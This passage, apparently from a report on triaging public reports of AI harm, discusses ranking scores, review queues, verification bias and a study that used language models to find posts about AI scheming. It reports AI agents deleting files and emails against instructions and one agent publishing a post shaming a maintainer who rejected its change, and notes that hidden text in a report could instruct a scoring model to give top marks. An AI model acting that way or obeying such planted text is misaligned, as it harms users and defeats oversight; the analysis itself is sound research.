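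Sidhu and colleagues also cite a finding that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, while automated monitors detected the rest. The figure comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's internal incident records for June 2020 to February 2024. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents.

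The original study covers faults in a service rather than harmful behaviour, and the "people" include Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. Among the severe incidents the team examined closely, 49.8% were performance problems and 35.7% were failed deployments. The remaining 14.5% were "invalid inference", where the model's output itself was wrong or of poor quality. These are the closest to what chatbot users might report, and according to the study, users often identified them.

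Chen and colleagues say the share was high because Microsoft had adapted many of its monitors from other kinds of cloud service and because 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Both conditions may have changed since early 2024. The researchers also found that many incidents reported by people went to the wrong team first and had to move to another. Doe may have had a similar problem if her email stayed with the support staff who answered it.

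The study supports the conclusion that monitors designed for ordinary faults miss some problems with a model's output, and that people notice some of these. It does not show that people report 38.3% of harmful AI behaviour. Even for Microsoft's services, 38.3% is a share of detected incidents. If other incidents went undetected, people reported a smaller share of the total.

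## Building a ranking score for AI reports

StreetLink's model ranked alerts about people sleeping rough by the chance that an outreach team would find the person. An organisation that receives reports of AI harm could reuse much of this design and rank reports by the chance that a reviewer would confirm the harm. But a search either succeeds or fails, while AI harm varies in severity from an insult to a death, and reviewers may disagree about whether it happened. People also have more reason to fake a report about a chatbot than an alert about someone sleeping rough, and AI tools let them write hundreds of fake reports.

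### What carries over from StreetLink

For AI reports, one equivalent of StreetLink's two models would predict whether reviewers will confirm a report, and the other would predict whether the existing process would select it for review. An organisation is probably neglecting the reports that are likely to be confirmed but unlikely to be selected. To train the selection model, the organisation has to keep a record of the reports that nobody opened. As with StreetLink's alerts, the confirmation model's scores are least reliable for the kinds of report that the existing process passes over.

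Detailed text is another sign of a useful report. Wilde and colleagues counted the words in each description and suggested that the counts indicate how useful an alert is. A report of AI harm is also easier to check if it gives the product, the date and the AI's exact answer. But a language model can now expand a one-line complaint into a page, so length is a weaker sign of usefulness than it was.

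This has already happened to curl, a free data-transfer program whose team takes reports of security flaws from the public. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report now involves AI. In a later post, quoted by Willison (2026), he described the reports as typically "very detailed and long". Yet the curl team confirms only 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. Checkable details, such as a working link to the conversation, are probably a better feature than word count.

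StreetLink detected duplicate alerts by comparing their places and times. AI reports have no location, so the rule for them has to compare the product, the behaviour and the wording. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 234 papers on sorting software bugs, incidents and alerts, puts removing duplicates before rating severity. It says the main difficulty is recognising duplicates that people have worded differently.

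Similar reports are not always duplicates. If ten people describe one widely shared incident, nine of the reports add little, but if a chatbot gave ten users the same dangerous advice, each report describes a separate harm. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem. One workable approach for a review queue is to group similar reports, check one or two from each group, and raise the group's severity according to the number of people affected.

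Testing on later months matters more for AI reports because the products and the reports change quickly. Curl received so many worthless AI-written reports in 2025 and early 2026 that it stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026. By April, Stenberg wrote that worthless reports were no longer a problem. A model trained on the 2025 reports would probably have ranked reports lower if they showed signs of AI writing. A test on other 2025 reports would have supported that rule, and only a test on reports from the following spring would have shown that it no longer worked.

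### A less clear target

An organisation that reviews AI reports first has to decide which events count as harm and how bad each one is. These decisions are more open to dispute than whether an outreach team found someone sleeping rough. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification of AI incidents that would make such decisions comparable between organisations.

The law is of limited use for ranking reports by severity. The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These deadlines can't be used to rank severity because they would put a power cut above a death. They presumably reflect how quickly the authorities need to act.

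Severity is also hard to judge from a new report. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the person reporting may not know how many users the system harmed or whether anyone can repair the damage. The company may be able to find this out from its own records, but only after it starts reviewing the report.

Reviewers may disagree even when they have all the facts. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that human ratings can vary substantially with the rater, the context and the wording of the instructions. This limits how accurate a model can appear. Suppose two reviewers check the same reports and give the same yes-or-no finding for 80% of them. On the other 20%, a model can agree with only one of the two, so its average agreement with them cannot exceed 90%. An organisation that never has two people check the same report cannot tell how much of a model's error comes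 from such disagreement.

### Probability, severity and review time

A ranking score can take account of how bad the harm would be and how long the report would take to check:

score = probability of confirmation × severity if confirmed ÷ review time

The result is the amount of harm, weighted by severity, that reviewers can expect to confirm per hour of work. Here are three invented reports:

| Report | Probability | Severity | Review time | Score per hour |
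|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot called a user an idiot (link to the conversation) | 95% | 1 | 5 minutes | 11.4 |
| An AI agent deleted a shop's customer records (partial screenshot) | 40% | 20 | 20 minutes | 24 |
| A chatbot told a teenager to stop taking insulin (a friend's account, no transcript) | 10% | 300 | 60 minutes | 30 |

Ranking by probability alone puts the insult at the top and the insulin report at the bottom, and the score reverses that order. In an hour, reviewers could check twelve reports like the insult and confirm about eleven trivial harms. Spending that hour on the insulin report instead would give them a one in ten chance of confirming that a chatbot had put a teenager's life at risk.

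The order depends on the severity figures, which are value judgements. A severity of 300 means the organisation considers the insulin advice as bad as 300 insults. If it chose 200, the insulin report's score would fall to 20 and the deleted records would come first.

Simple grades of seriousness would not work here, because they show which harm is worse but not how much worse, which the formula requires. Suppose the organisation graded the three harms 1, 3 and 5 and put those numbers into the formula. The scores would be 11.4 for the insult, 3.6 for the deleted records and 0.5 for the insulin advice, which is the same order as ranking by probability.

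The probabilities also have to be accurate, because an error in one can change a report's score and therefore its place. A model that ranks by probability alone only has to get the order right, even if every figure is too high. If the true chance for the insulin report were 5%, its score would be 15, below that of the deleted records. Grave harms are presumably rare among past findings, so a model has few examples for estimating their probability.

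Adopting this score may lower an organisation's hit rate. In the example, a report with a 10% chance of confirmation would rank above one with a 95% chance. The gain, measured as a difference in hit rates, could then be negative even if reviewers were finding more serious harm. The organisation should therefore also compare the total severity of harm confirmed per hour of review. This total will vary widely from month to month, because a single severe case can outweigh hundreds of minor ones.

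### What a model learns from confirmed reports

A model trained on past reviews does not predict harm directly. It predicts whether a reviewer will confirm the report, which Guerdan and colleagues would call a "proxy" for harm. Let V = 1 if a reviewer who checked the report would confirm it, and let Y* = 1, as before, if the report describes real harm. If reviewers never confirm a false report, then

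P(V = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) × P(V = 1 | Y* = 1, X)

The last term is the share of real harms that reviewers confirm, which can differ between kinds of report. Suppose that 20% of reports describe real harm, whether or not they include a transcript, and that reviewers confirm 90% of the real harms that come with a transcript but only 30% of those that don't. Reviewers will then confirm harm in 18% of reports with a transcript and 6% of those without. A model trained on these findings will give reports with a transcript three times the probability it gives the others, although both kinds are equally likely to describe real harm.

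That may be sensible if the aim is to confirm as many reports as possible, because reviews that end without a finding take up time. But harm that leaves little evidence will always rank low. The woman who emailed OpenAI about her stalker could not see his conversations, so this kind of model would probably have scored her report low.

Testing the model on more findings by the same reviewers will not reveal the problem, because the new findings contain the same errors. Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with other outcomes that experts expect to correlate with the harm. For AI reports, these might include successful appeals, later changes to the product or a second team's findings.

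They also recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues proposed. The test is to imagine that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. A model that perfectly predicted a company's findings would still give a low score to a harmful answer that broke no company rule, and it would repeat every mistake that reviewers regularly make.

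### A language model that scored 183,420 posts

StreetLink's model needed to learn from thousands of past outcomes. A language model can score reports without past outcomes by following written instructions. It doesn't learn from the existing process's choices, but its scores depend on what the people who wrote the instructions imagine a credible report looks like.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has tried this on a large scale with public posts on X. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as an AI agent ignoring instructions not to delete files. Although the posts were not reports to a company, the task was similar because the team had to find a few credible cases among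 millions of posts.

| Stage, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that a keyword search collected | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts that passed a first screen by a language model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that a stronger language model scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

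The search collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A fast, cheap language model then screened the posts, rating each one's relevance as none, low, medium or high. The team instructed it to choose the higher rating when a post's relevance was unclear. But the team describes the posts that passed using its definition of "high", which suggests that the screen dropped posts rated "medium".

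Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts, including the text in screenshots. It scored the evidence for scheming from 0 to 9 and rated any harm on a separate scale, so that a minor incident with good evidence would score higher than a dramatic claim with none. A post needed a score of at least 5 to qualify, which meant clear evidence that scheming or related behaviour was a more likely explanation than ordinary error.

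The evidence score overlaps with the harm score, because more severe behaviour can raise a post's evidence score from 7 to 8. The harm scale has seven levels, from none to catastrophic, but the answer format in the published prompt leaves out "very low" and "catastrophic". A model that followed the format could not record the worst level.

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an AI agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected a change it had proposed. The same dataset includes a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot's conversations were linked to a murder-suicide, which must have scored lower. That may be right for a measure of how strong the evidence of scheming is, but an organisation that ordered its reviews by this score alone would review the blog post incident before the murder-suicide.

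The team merged duplicates in three steps. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which turned 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least somewhat similar. This left 690 groups. Finally, the team inspected every group with three or more posts, apparently with help from Claude Opus 4.6, which they list as software for this step.

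The inspection found mistakes that would probably also occur in a review queue. The software had merged six posts about Claude deleting data, although they came from different users and described different events. It had done the same with five posts about Replit, a coding service. However, 112 posts did describe a single incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, and these made up an eighth of all the posts that scored 5 or more.

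### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts and nine language models scored the same 52 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ is proportional to (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of posts that one rater scored i and the other scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two raters' scores were unrelated. A three-point gap between scores counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

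Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus. This does not show that the model is better than an expert, because the consensus is easier to agree with than either expert alone. It was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and averaging cancels out some of each person's errors. The team also used these 52 posts to choose the best of the nine models, which tends to make the chosen model look slightly better than it is.

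The team chose some posts that contained examples of each behaviour it had identified and others that contained no evidence of scheming, rather than drawing posts at random. Clear cases tend to produce higher agreement than borderline ones. The result suggests the model can apply the scoring rules roughly as the experts do, but it cannot show how often the model misses an incident in the full collection.

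Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not report checking a random sample of the posts rejected at either stage. The first screen dropped 3,208,530 posts. If one in 10,000 of them described a credible incident, the screen missed about 320. The stronger model scored another 182,525 posts below 5. If one in 200 of those deserved a higher score, the model missed about 910, more than the 895 it found. The true rates are unknown, but the team could have estimated them by reading a random sample of the rejected posts, which it had already collected.

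The gap also affects the study's main finding, that monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 while the number of posts passing the first screen rose only 1.7 times. If the models missed the same share of incidents each month, the nearly fivefold increase would still be right. But if newer posts had clearer screenshots, the models may have caught a larger share of incidents in later months. The authors accept that wider use of AI agents or changes in what people post could explain some of the increase. Eastern Eye reported that the project, which is still running, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. If the method has not changed, monthly incidents had fallen well below their February and March levels by June.

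### Fakes, campaigns and floods

A false alert to StreetLink wasted an outreach team's time but gained the sender very little. Someone who falsely reports harmful AI behaviour may want to damage the company, win a dispute or get another user banned, and a convincing screenshot of a chatbot's answer is easy to fake.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to limit fakes by telling the model to give lower scores to advertising, jokes and implausible evidence. They consider links to shared conversations reliable because users cannot alter them, but they accept that some of their incidents may be based on fake screenshots. A company can detect fakes more reliably by comparing a transcript with its own records, but a public body or researcher usually needs the company's help to do this. Even a genuine transcript can mislead if the user pushed the chatbot into giving the harmful answer.

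The team told the model to give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, which would exclude people harmed by someone else's use of AI. The model did not follow this rule strictly, since at least one counted incident rests on an email exchange instead. A sender might also make the model depart from its instructions on purpose. For example, they could hide text in a report that tells the model to give it the top score.

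Reporters can also manipulate severity scores. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that estimate a bug's severity partly from the emotional tone of the report. In a queue of AI reports, this would reward people for sounding alarmed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed their model to score the behaviour and ignore the user's reaction, which seems a better rule.

A model for AI reports might also count similar reports from the past week, as StreetLink's model counted earlier alerts nearby. A group with a grievance could then push its complaint to the top by sending it hundreds of times. Grouping similar reports before scoring them removes most of this advantage, and it is fairer than discarding them because an organised campaign may be about a real harm.

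Large numbers of machine-written reports are already a documented problem in software security. Google temporarily stopped accepting some reports through its reward programme for open-source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Markovic (2026) reported in October, in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, that the submissions had overwhelmed reviewers. Google had warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist.

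Before curl ended its rewards, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned some reporters, although a banned user can open a new account. The worthless reports stopped being a problem after the rewards ended, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so it is hard to know which change mattered more. Most people who report AI harm don't expect a payment, so they have one less motive for sending false reports in bulk.

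Curl received more reports even as their quality improved. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, according to the post that Willison quotes. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities was at least as high as in 2024, so the number of confirmed vulnerabilities must have risen roughly as fast as the number of reports. Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs. A filter that removed only worthless reports would therefore have left curl's reviewers with most of the work.

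The same may happen with reports of AI harm. StreetLink needed volunteers to read its alerts, but a language model can now read every report, as in the screen of more than three million posts. Checking a report is harder to automate, because a reviewer may have to contact the person affected, for example, and a language model's verdict can't replace that check. Verification therefore now limits how many reports can be reviewed.

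### People who report less, or less fluently

A ranking model can only rank the reports it receives, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect that many users never report unexpected AI behaviour. People with less technical knowledge may not recognise that something has gone wrong, and confidentiality rules may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Many X users work in technology, so the study probably contains more incidents with coding agents than with chatbots that people use at home. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help members of the public with limited technical knowledge report incidents. Recall at k covers only harmful reports that someone has sent, so it cannot measure how many incidents go unreported.

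A model can add to the inequality by giving lower scores to reports from people who write less well. If reviewers confirmed fewer reports in broken English because those reports were harder to follow, a model trained on their findings will rank similar reports lower. Lowering the score of text that looks machine-written could also harm these users, since some of them will have used a chatbot to translate or edit their report.

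Wilde and colleagues looked for bias in their model by comparing alerts across gender and age groups. A company may not know the age or first language of the people who report, so it may not be able to do the same. It can instead write two versions of the same report, one fluent and one with mistakes, and score both. Both versions describe the same event, so any difference in score must come from the writing, and the test needs no verified outcome.

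## Deciding the order of review when time is short

A severity-weighted score compares reports at one moment, but the queue changes while reviewers work through it. Suppose two reports have the same score. In one, a chatbot is still giving new users a dangerous answer. In the other, an AI agent deleted a shop's files last week. Each day of delay adds harm only in the first case. The second report may still be urgent if the agent's logs will soon expire, because after that nobody can confirm what happened. A score calculated on arrival doesn't account for continuing harm or expiring logs. It also leaves out how busy the reviewers are, and reports can come in surges, as StreetLink's alerts did in bad weather.

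### How waiting times grow

Under Little's law from queueing theory, the average wait equals the backlog divided by the number of cases completed per period (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). In the earlier example, 10,000 reports arrive each month and reviewers check 1,000. If they kept every report and always reviewed the oldest first, a report that arrived after one month would have 9,000 ahead of it and wait nine months.

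Waits can also grow sharply when reviewers are only just keeping up. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation that Facebook used to test changes to its review queues. It replays past cases against reviewers' actual schedules, and staff can add cases to imitate a surge, such as during an election. In one test, a group of reviewers had 1,660 hours available, and a proposed change raised their workload by about 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The average time from a case's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343, because reviewers with almost no spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell.

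Checking one report thoroughly makes the others wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this trade-off for people who check drafts written by AI. In its formula, the best amount of checking rises with the chance of an error and falls as waiting becomes more harmful. During a surge in reports, a reviewer might therefore do better to stop an inconclusive check after 20 minutes than to spend the full hour on it.

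### How social platforms order their queues

In 2021, Facebook sorted posts that users reported or software flagged into review queues by attributes such as language and suspected violation. Makhijani and colleagues describe a "review value" that can depend on a post's predicted views, its severity and the time needed to review it. A severe post that many people are about to see and that takes seconds to check would come first. For AI reports, the closest equivalent to predicted views is the number of users likely to get the same harmful answer, which a company may be able to estimate from its logs.

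A queue ordered only by value can leave some cases waiting indefinitely. For cases with a deadline, Facebook's team tested a formula that adds a term for time already spent waiting:

priority = probability of escalation + α × waiting term

In the simulation, a larger α meant fewer cases missed the deadline but urgent ones waited longer. The team also compared two ways of dividing reviewers between groups of queues. One was a strict ranking of the groups, and the other guaranteed the lower-priority group 40% of reviewers' picks whenever it had cases. The strict ranking achieved more review value when reviewers were scarce, but the guaranteed share achieved more when there were enough reviewers.

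*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) lists three review orders that platforms use. One ranks posts by their probability of breaking the rules. The other two multiply that probability by a post's recent views or by its predicted future views. All three can waste reviews on posts that are about to lose their audience.

Their example has one text post and one video arriving in each period, and reviewers have time for only one review per period. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos do no more harm, and the other half spread and do 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video has the higher expected harm (15 against 10), so ranking by expected harm always puts it first. Reviewers then never reach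 the text posts, which do 10 units of harm per period. If reviewers instead let each new video wait one period, review it only if it spreads, and otherwise review the new text post, the average harm falls to 8 units per period.

Gocmen and colleagues built a simplified rule on this idea. In simulations, it needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours than existing methods to prevent the same number of harmful views. The simulations used real YouTube viewing histories but made-up probabilities that a video broke the rules. An organisation could similarly let a report of a strange answer wait a day to see whether others report the same thing. That would be a mistake if the harm could be irreversible or the evidence might be gone by then.

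### Reviewers who choose their own order

Reviewers do not always follow the order on their screen. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 of Reddit's volunteer moderators, seeking a variety of practices rather than a representative sample. Of the 106 who used the site's queue of reported and filtered posts, 56 worked straight through it at least some of the time. One moderator wrote that "the order is irrelevant" because the aim was to review every report. That is reasonable when a moderator can clear the queue, as another usually did in under ten minutes. But when reviewers can check only a tenth of the reports, the order determines which ones they check.

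Some other moderators took the newest reports first because those discussions were still going on. Others thought it fairer to start with the oldest, and some dealt with the easy cases first. The moderator who gave the study its title advised looking for clusters of reports, as a firefighter would look for several alarms in one place, and a score that treats each report separately would miss these clusters.

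More than 84% of the respondents at least sometimes left the queue to find context, such as the rest of a conversation or a user's history. Some left difficult reports for a colleague. A high position in the queue therefore does not guarantee a review. This is another reason to record which reports reviewers opened.

A shared ranking can also waste time, because everyone starts at the top. Almost three-quarters of the moderators had found themselves working on the same report as someone else. In *Modeling the Modqueue*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) had earlier simulated teams of two to ten moderators sharing a list of 100 equally long reports, with each moderator picking the first or second unfinished report. On average, the teams took 2.7 times the shortest possible time, and teams of ten took more than four times that minimum. The researchers suggest showing moderators different orders.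 Facebook's system instead assigned a case to each reviewer who became free, which should prevent most of this duplicated work.

### Weighing a mistake against a delay

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) offers a rule for deciding which posts should join the review queue. In its model, software decides whether to keep or remove each new post and whether to also send it to a reviewer. The only information the software has about a post is its type, meaning the features the software can detect. Posts of the same type differ in how harmful they are, and only a reviewer can tell which ones do harm.

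The software first estimates the average loss per period from keeping posts of that type and the average loss from removing them. It chooses the action with the smaller loss, r. If people would see the post for ℓ periods, the expected loss from leaving the decision to the software is r × ℓ. A review could avoid that loss but would make other posts wait. Lykouris and Weng measure this delay by Q, the number of similar posts already in the queue, and admit the new post if

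β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The constant β sets how long a queue the platform will accept. When a reviewer is free, they get the oldest post of the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

Because Q changes, the standard for admission rises during a surge and falls when reviewers have time. A fixed standard can fail badly. Suppose one post arrives per period and reviewers can check one every two periods. If the platform admits every post and reviewers take the oldest first, the queue grows until posts lose their audience before anyone reviews them, so in the long run this policy does almost no better than reviewing nothing.

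The rule often favours borderline posts, because the software is most likely to get those wrong. Whether it also favours borderline AI reports depends on what happens to a report that nobody reviews. For example, three reports might ask a company to suspend a user for harassment. The table shows the expected daily loss if nobody reviews them. A day of missed harassment counts as a loss of 1 unit in the first two loss columns and 9 units in the last. A day of wrongful suspension counts as a loss of 1 unit.

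| Chance that the report is right | No automatic suspension | Automatic suspension possible | Automatic suspension possible, missed harm nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the company can act only after a review, the report with the highest score should come first. If software can suspend accounts without a review, it can handle the 95% report with little risk of error, and the 50% report benefits most from review. If missing real harm is nine times as bad as wrongly suspending a user, suspending and not suspending have the same expected harm for the 10% report. That report should then come first, followed by the 50% report and the 95% report, which is the reverse of the order by score.

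Whether a report joins the queue also depends on how many similar reports are already waiting. In the middle column of losses, with ℓ = 40 days and β = 0.5, the 50% report is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10, so it joins if at most ten are waiting. The 95% report is worth only 1, so it joins if at most one is waiting.

Most AI reports probably belong in the first column of losses. Software can suspend an account or block an answer, but it usually takes a person to help someone who has been harmed or to find out why a model behaved as it did. For most reports, then, a sensible starting point is to review those with the highest severity-weighted scores first.

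### A place in the queue for learning

So far we have assumed that the software is given the average harm of each type of post. In practice it has to learn this from the reviewed posts alone. A common solution is to assume that unfamiliar types cause the largest loss consistent with the data. Lykouris and Weng show that this can still fail, because the rule counts only a review's benefit for the present post.

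In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The software has data on text posts but none on videos, which start to arrive only after text posts have filled the queue. Videos also keep their audience for only a ninety-sixth as long. Even under the worst assumption about videos, reviewing a text post prevents more harm, so reviewers always choose text posts. Because no videos are reviewed, the software's estimate of their average harm stays at zero, and it leaves them all up. A few reviews would have shown that the software should remove videos automatically.

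The remedy is a separate queue with room for one post. A post enters if the queue is empty and the reviews so far do not show clearly whether the software should keep or remove posts of that type. Reviewers check this post before any other. In a simulation of a similar case over 100,000 periods, the original rule never sent a video to a reviewer, while the version with the separate queue soon identified videos as harmful. The queue takes little reviewer time because the number of posts that need it grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods.

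An organisation could reserve a place in the learning queue for reports about a new product or an unfamiliar kind of harm. Unlike random review, the learning queue selects types of report on which the model has little data and stops selecting them once it has enough findings. Those findings therefore do not represent all the reports awaiting review.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a related problem, in which a language model answers questions and can pass them to busy experts. If early results make the model look too reliable, the system stops consulting experts and never gets the answers that would correct its estimate of the model's accuracy. Their method assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, which sends more of the unfamiliar cases to experts, and it has no separate learning queue. Expert answers in their setting improve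 only the decision about when to ask for help, whereas human reviews in Lykouris and Weng's model also change what the software does with posts that nobody reviews.

### What does not hold for AI reports

Both models assume that a reviewer always learns the truth, which Lykouris and Weng name as a limitation of their model. This assumption is the least likely to hold for AI reports. A report is often borderline because it has no transcript, and a reviewer may be no more able than the software to settle it. Using the middle column of losses, if a reviewer would be right about the 50% report only 55% of the time, a review reduces the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.45. If the 10% report includes a link that settles the matter, reviewing it removes the whole expected loss of 0.10, twice as large a reduction. Reviewers should therefore prefer uncertain reports that they have a good chance of resolving.

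Mistaken findings also undermine the learning queue. If reviewers reject most true reports that lack a transcript, the software will predict with high confidence that such reports are harmless and stop sending them to that queue.

Lykouris and Weng also assume that the platform knows how long a post will attract views, that a post does the same harm in every period, and that the average harm of each type stays the same. A company may not know how long a chatbot will keep giving a dangerous answer. A stalker's behaviour can get worse, and a model update can change which reports are credible. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) argues that a similar assumption of stability is reasonable because moderation decisions take minutes to hours, but that argument is weaker for reports that wait for weeks.

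In Lykouris and Weng's model, a late review allows more harm but is as accurate as an early one. For AI reports, a late review may also be less accurate, because users delete conversations and companies replace the model version that gave the reported answer. An organisation can reduce this loss of evidence by saving the conversation, the logs and the model version when a report arrives, even if nobody will review it for weeks.

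## How missing outcomes distort the measured gain

In the 10,000-report example, the new model's top 1,000 reports consisted of 400 that reviewers had checked, of which 160 were harmful, and 600 that nobody had checked. Whether the model would beat the existing process depended on how many of those 600 were harmful. Algebra shows how far the missing outcomes can move the measured gain, and in which direction.

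### The size and direction of the error

Let c be the share of the model's top k that reviewers have checked. Let h₁ be the share harmful among those checked reports and h₀ the share harmful among the unchecked ones. The true hit rate at k is a weighted average:

true hit rate = c × h₁ + (1 − c) × h₀

The records contain c and h₁ but not h₀. The reviewed-only hit rate is simply h₁, and the confirmed rate is c × h₁. Subtracting the true hit rate from each gives their errors:

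reviewed-only rate − true hit rate = (1 − c) × (h₁ − h₀)

confirmed rate − true hit rate = −(1 − c) × h₀

Since h₀ cannot be negative, the confirmed rate can be too low but never too high. It is a floor under the true hit rate. The reviewed-only rate can err either way, depending on whether the checked reports are more or less often harmful than the unchecked ones. In the example, c is 0.4 and h₁ is 40%, and the existing process has a hit rate of 34%:

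| Harmful among the 600 unchecked | True hit rate | Error of the reviewed-only rate (40%) | Error of the confirmed rate (16%) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | +24 points | 0 | −18 points |
| 20% | 28% | +12 points | −12 points | −6 points |
| 30% | 34% | +6 points | −18 points | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | −24 points | +6 points |
| 60% | 52% | −12 points | −36 points | +18 points |

Some of the difference between h₁ and h₀ may come from recorded features, which an analyst can see. The rest comes from how reviewers chose among reports that look the same in the data. Schubert and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe this for medical tests, and the same rule holds for reports with identical recorded features:

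odds of harm if checked = overall odds of harm × (chance that reviewers check a harmful report ÷ chance that they check a harmless one)

If reviewers are better than chance at spotting harmful reports, the ratio is above 1 and the reviewed-only rate is too high. The error grows with the reviewers' skill, so skilled reviewers in the existing process make its proposed replacement look better.

The reviewed-only rate is too low when reviewers tend to skip harmful reports. This could happen if they deal with easy cases first, as some Reddit moderators do, and hard cases are more often harmful. StreetLink's volunteers had a similar effect when they skipped alerts near known hotspots.

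### What the reviewers had seen

Now suppose the organisation asks its reviewers how they chose. They had favoured reports with a convincing transcript, which users attach as an image and which the model's data does not record. In the high band, the full picture would look like this:

| High-band reports | Number | Harmful | Checked | Harmful among checked | Unchecked | Harmful among unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
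| Convincing transcript | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 700 | 308 | 300 | 132 |
| No convincing transcript | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 100 | 12 | 900 | 108 |
| Total | 2,000 | 560 (28%) | 800 | 320 (40%) | 1,200 | 240 (20%) |

In each of the first two rows, checked and unchecked reports are harmful equally often. The totals differ by a factor of two because most checked reports have a transcript and most unchecked ones do not. The same habit has a larger effect in the low band, where 10% of checked reports are harmful, compared with 2% of unchecked ones.

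The 600 unchecked reports in the model's top 1,000 all come from the high band, and 20% of them, or 120, are harmful. The top 1,000 cont, in total, 160 + 120 = 280 harmful reports, a true hit rate of 28%. The existing process found 340. The apparent gain of six percentage points is really a loss of six, and the organisation would find 60 fewer harmful reports a month if it switched to the model.

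The model's 28% is also the share of harmful reports in the whole high band, so drawing 1,000 high-band reports at random would work equally well. Reviewers did better because they looked at the transcripts. If the organisation recorded which reports had a convincing transcript, it could review the 1,000 high-band reports with one and find 440 harmful reports, 100 more than the existing process finds.

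Calculating recall requires the total number of harmful reports, which is 736. The high band contains 560 of them. The low band contains the other 176, made up of the 20 that reviewers found and 156 (2%) of the 7,800 unchecked reports. The records include only the 340 harmful reports that reviewers found, and dividing by 340 gives an "apparent" recall. The table compares the apparent figures with the true ones, and with those we would see if there were no unrecorded cue and the unchecked reports in each band were harmful as often as the checked ones.

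| Measure | Apparent | True if there were no unrecorded cue | True with the transcript cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's hit rate | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| Existing process's hit rate | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Gain | +6 points | +6 points | −6 points |
| Model's recall | 160 of 340 (47%) | 400 of 1,600 (25%) | 280 of 736 (38%) |
| Existing process's recall | 340 of 340 (100%) | 340 of 1,600 (21%) | 340 of 736 (46%) |

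Apparent recall is too high in both cases. The existing process always has an apparent recall of 100%, because the only reports recorded as harmful are the ones it found.

### The same error in medicine

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. It arises when a study of a first test uses only the patients who went on to have a definitive one, such as a biopsy. Doctors mostly give the definitive test to patients whose first test was abnormal. Schubert and colleagues cite 1978 work on the problem by David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein.

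*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of cancer screening. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group are typical of that group, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detected only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

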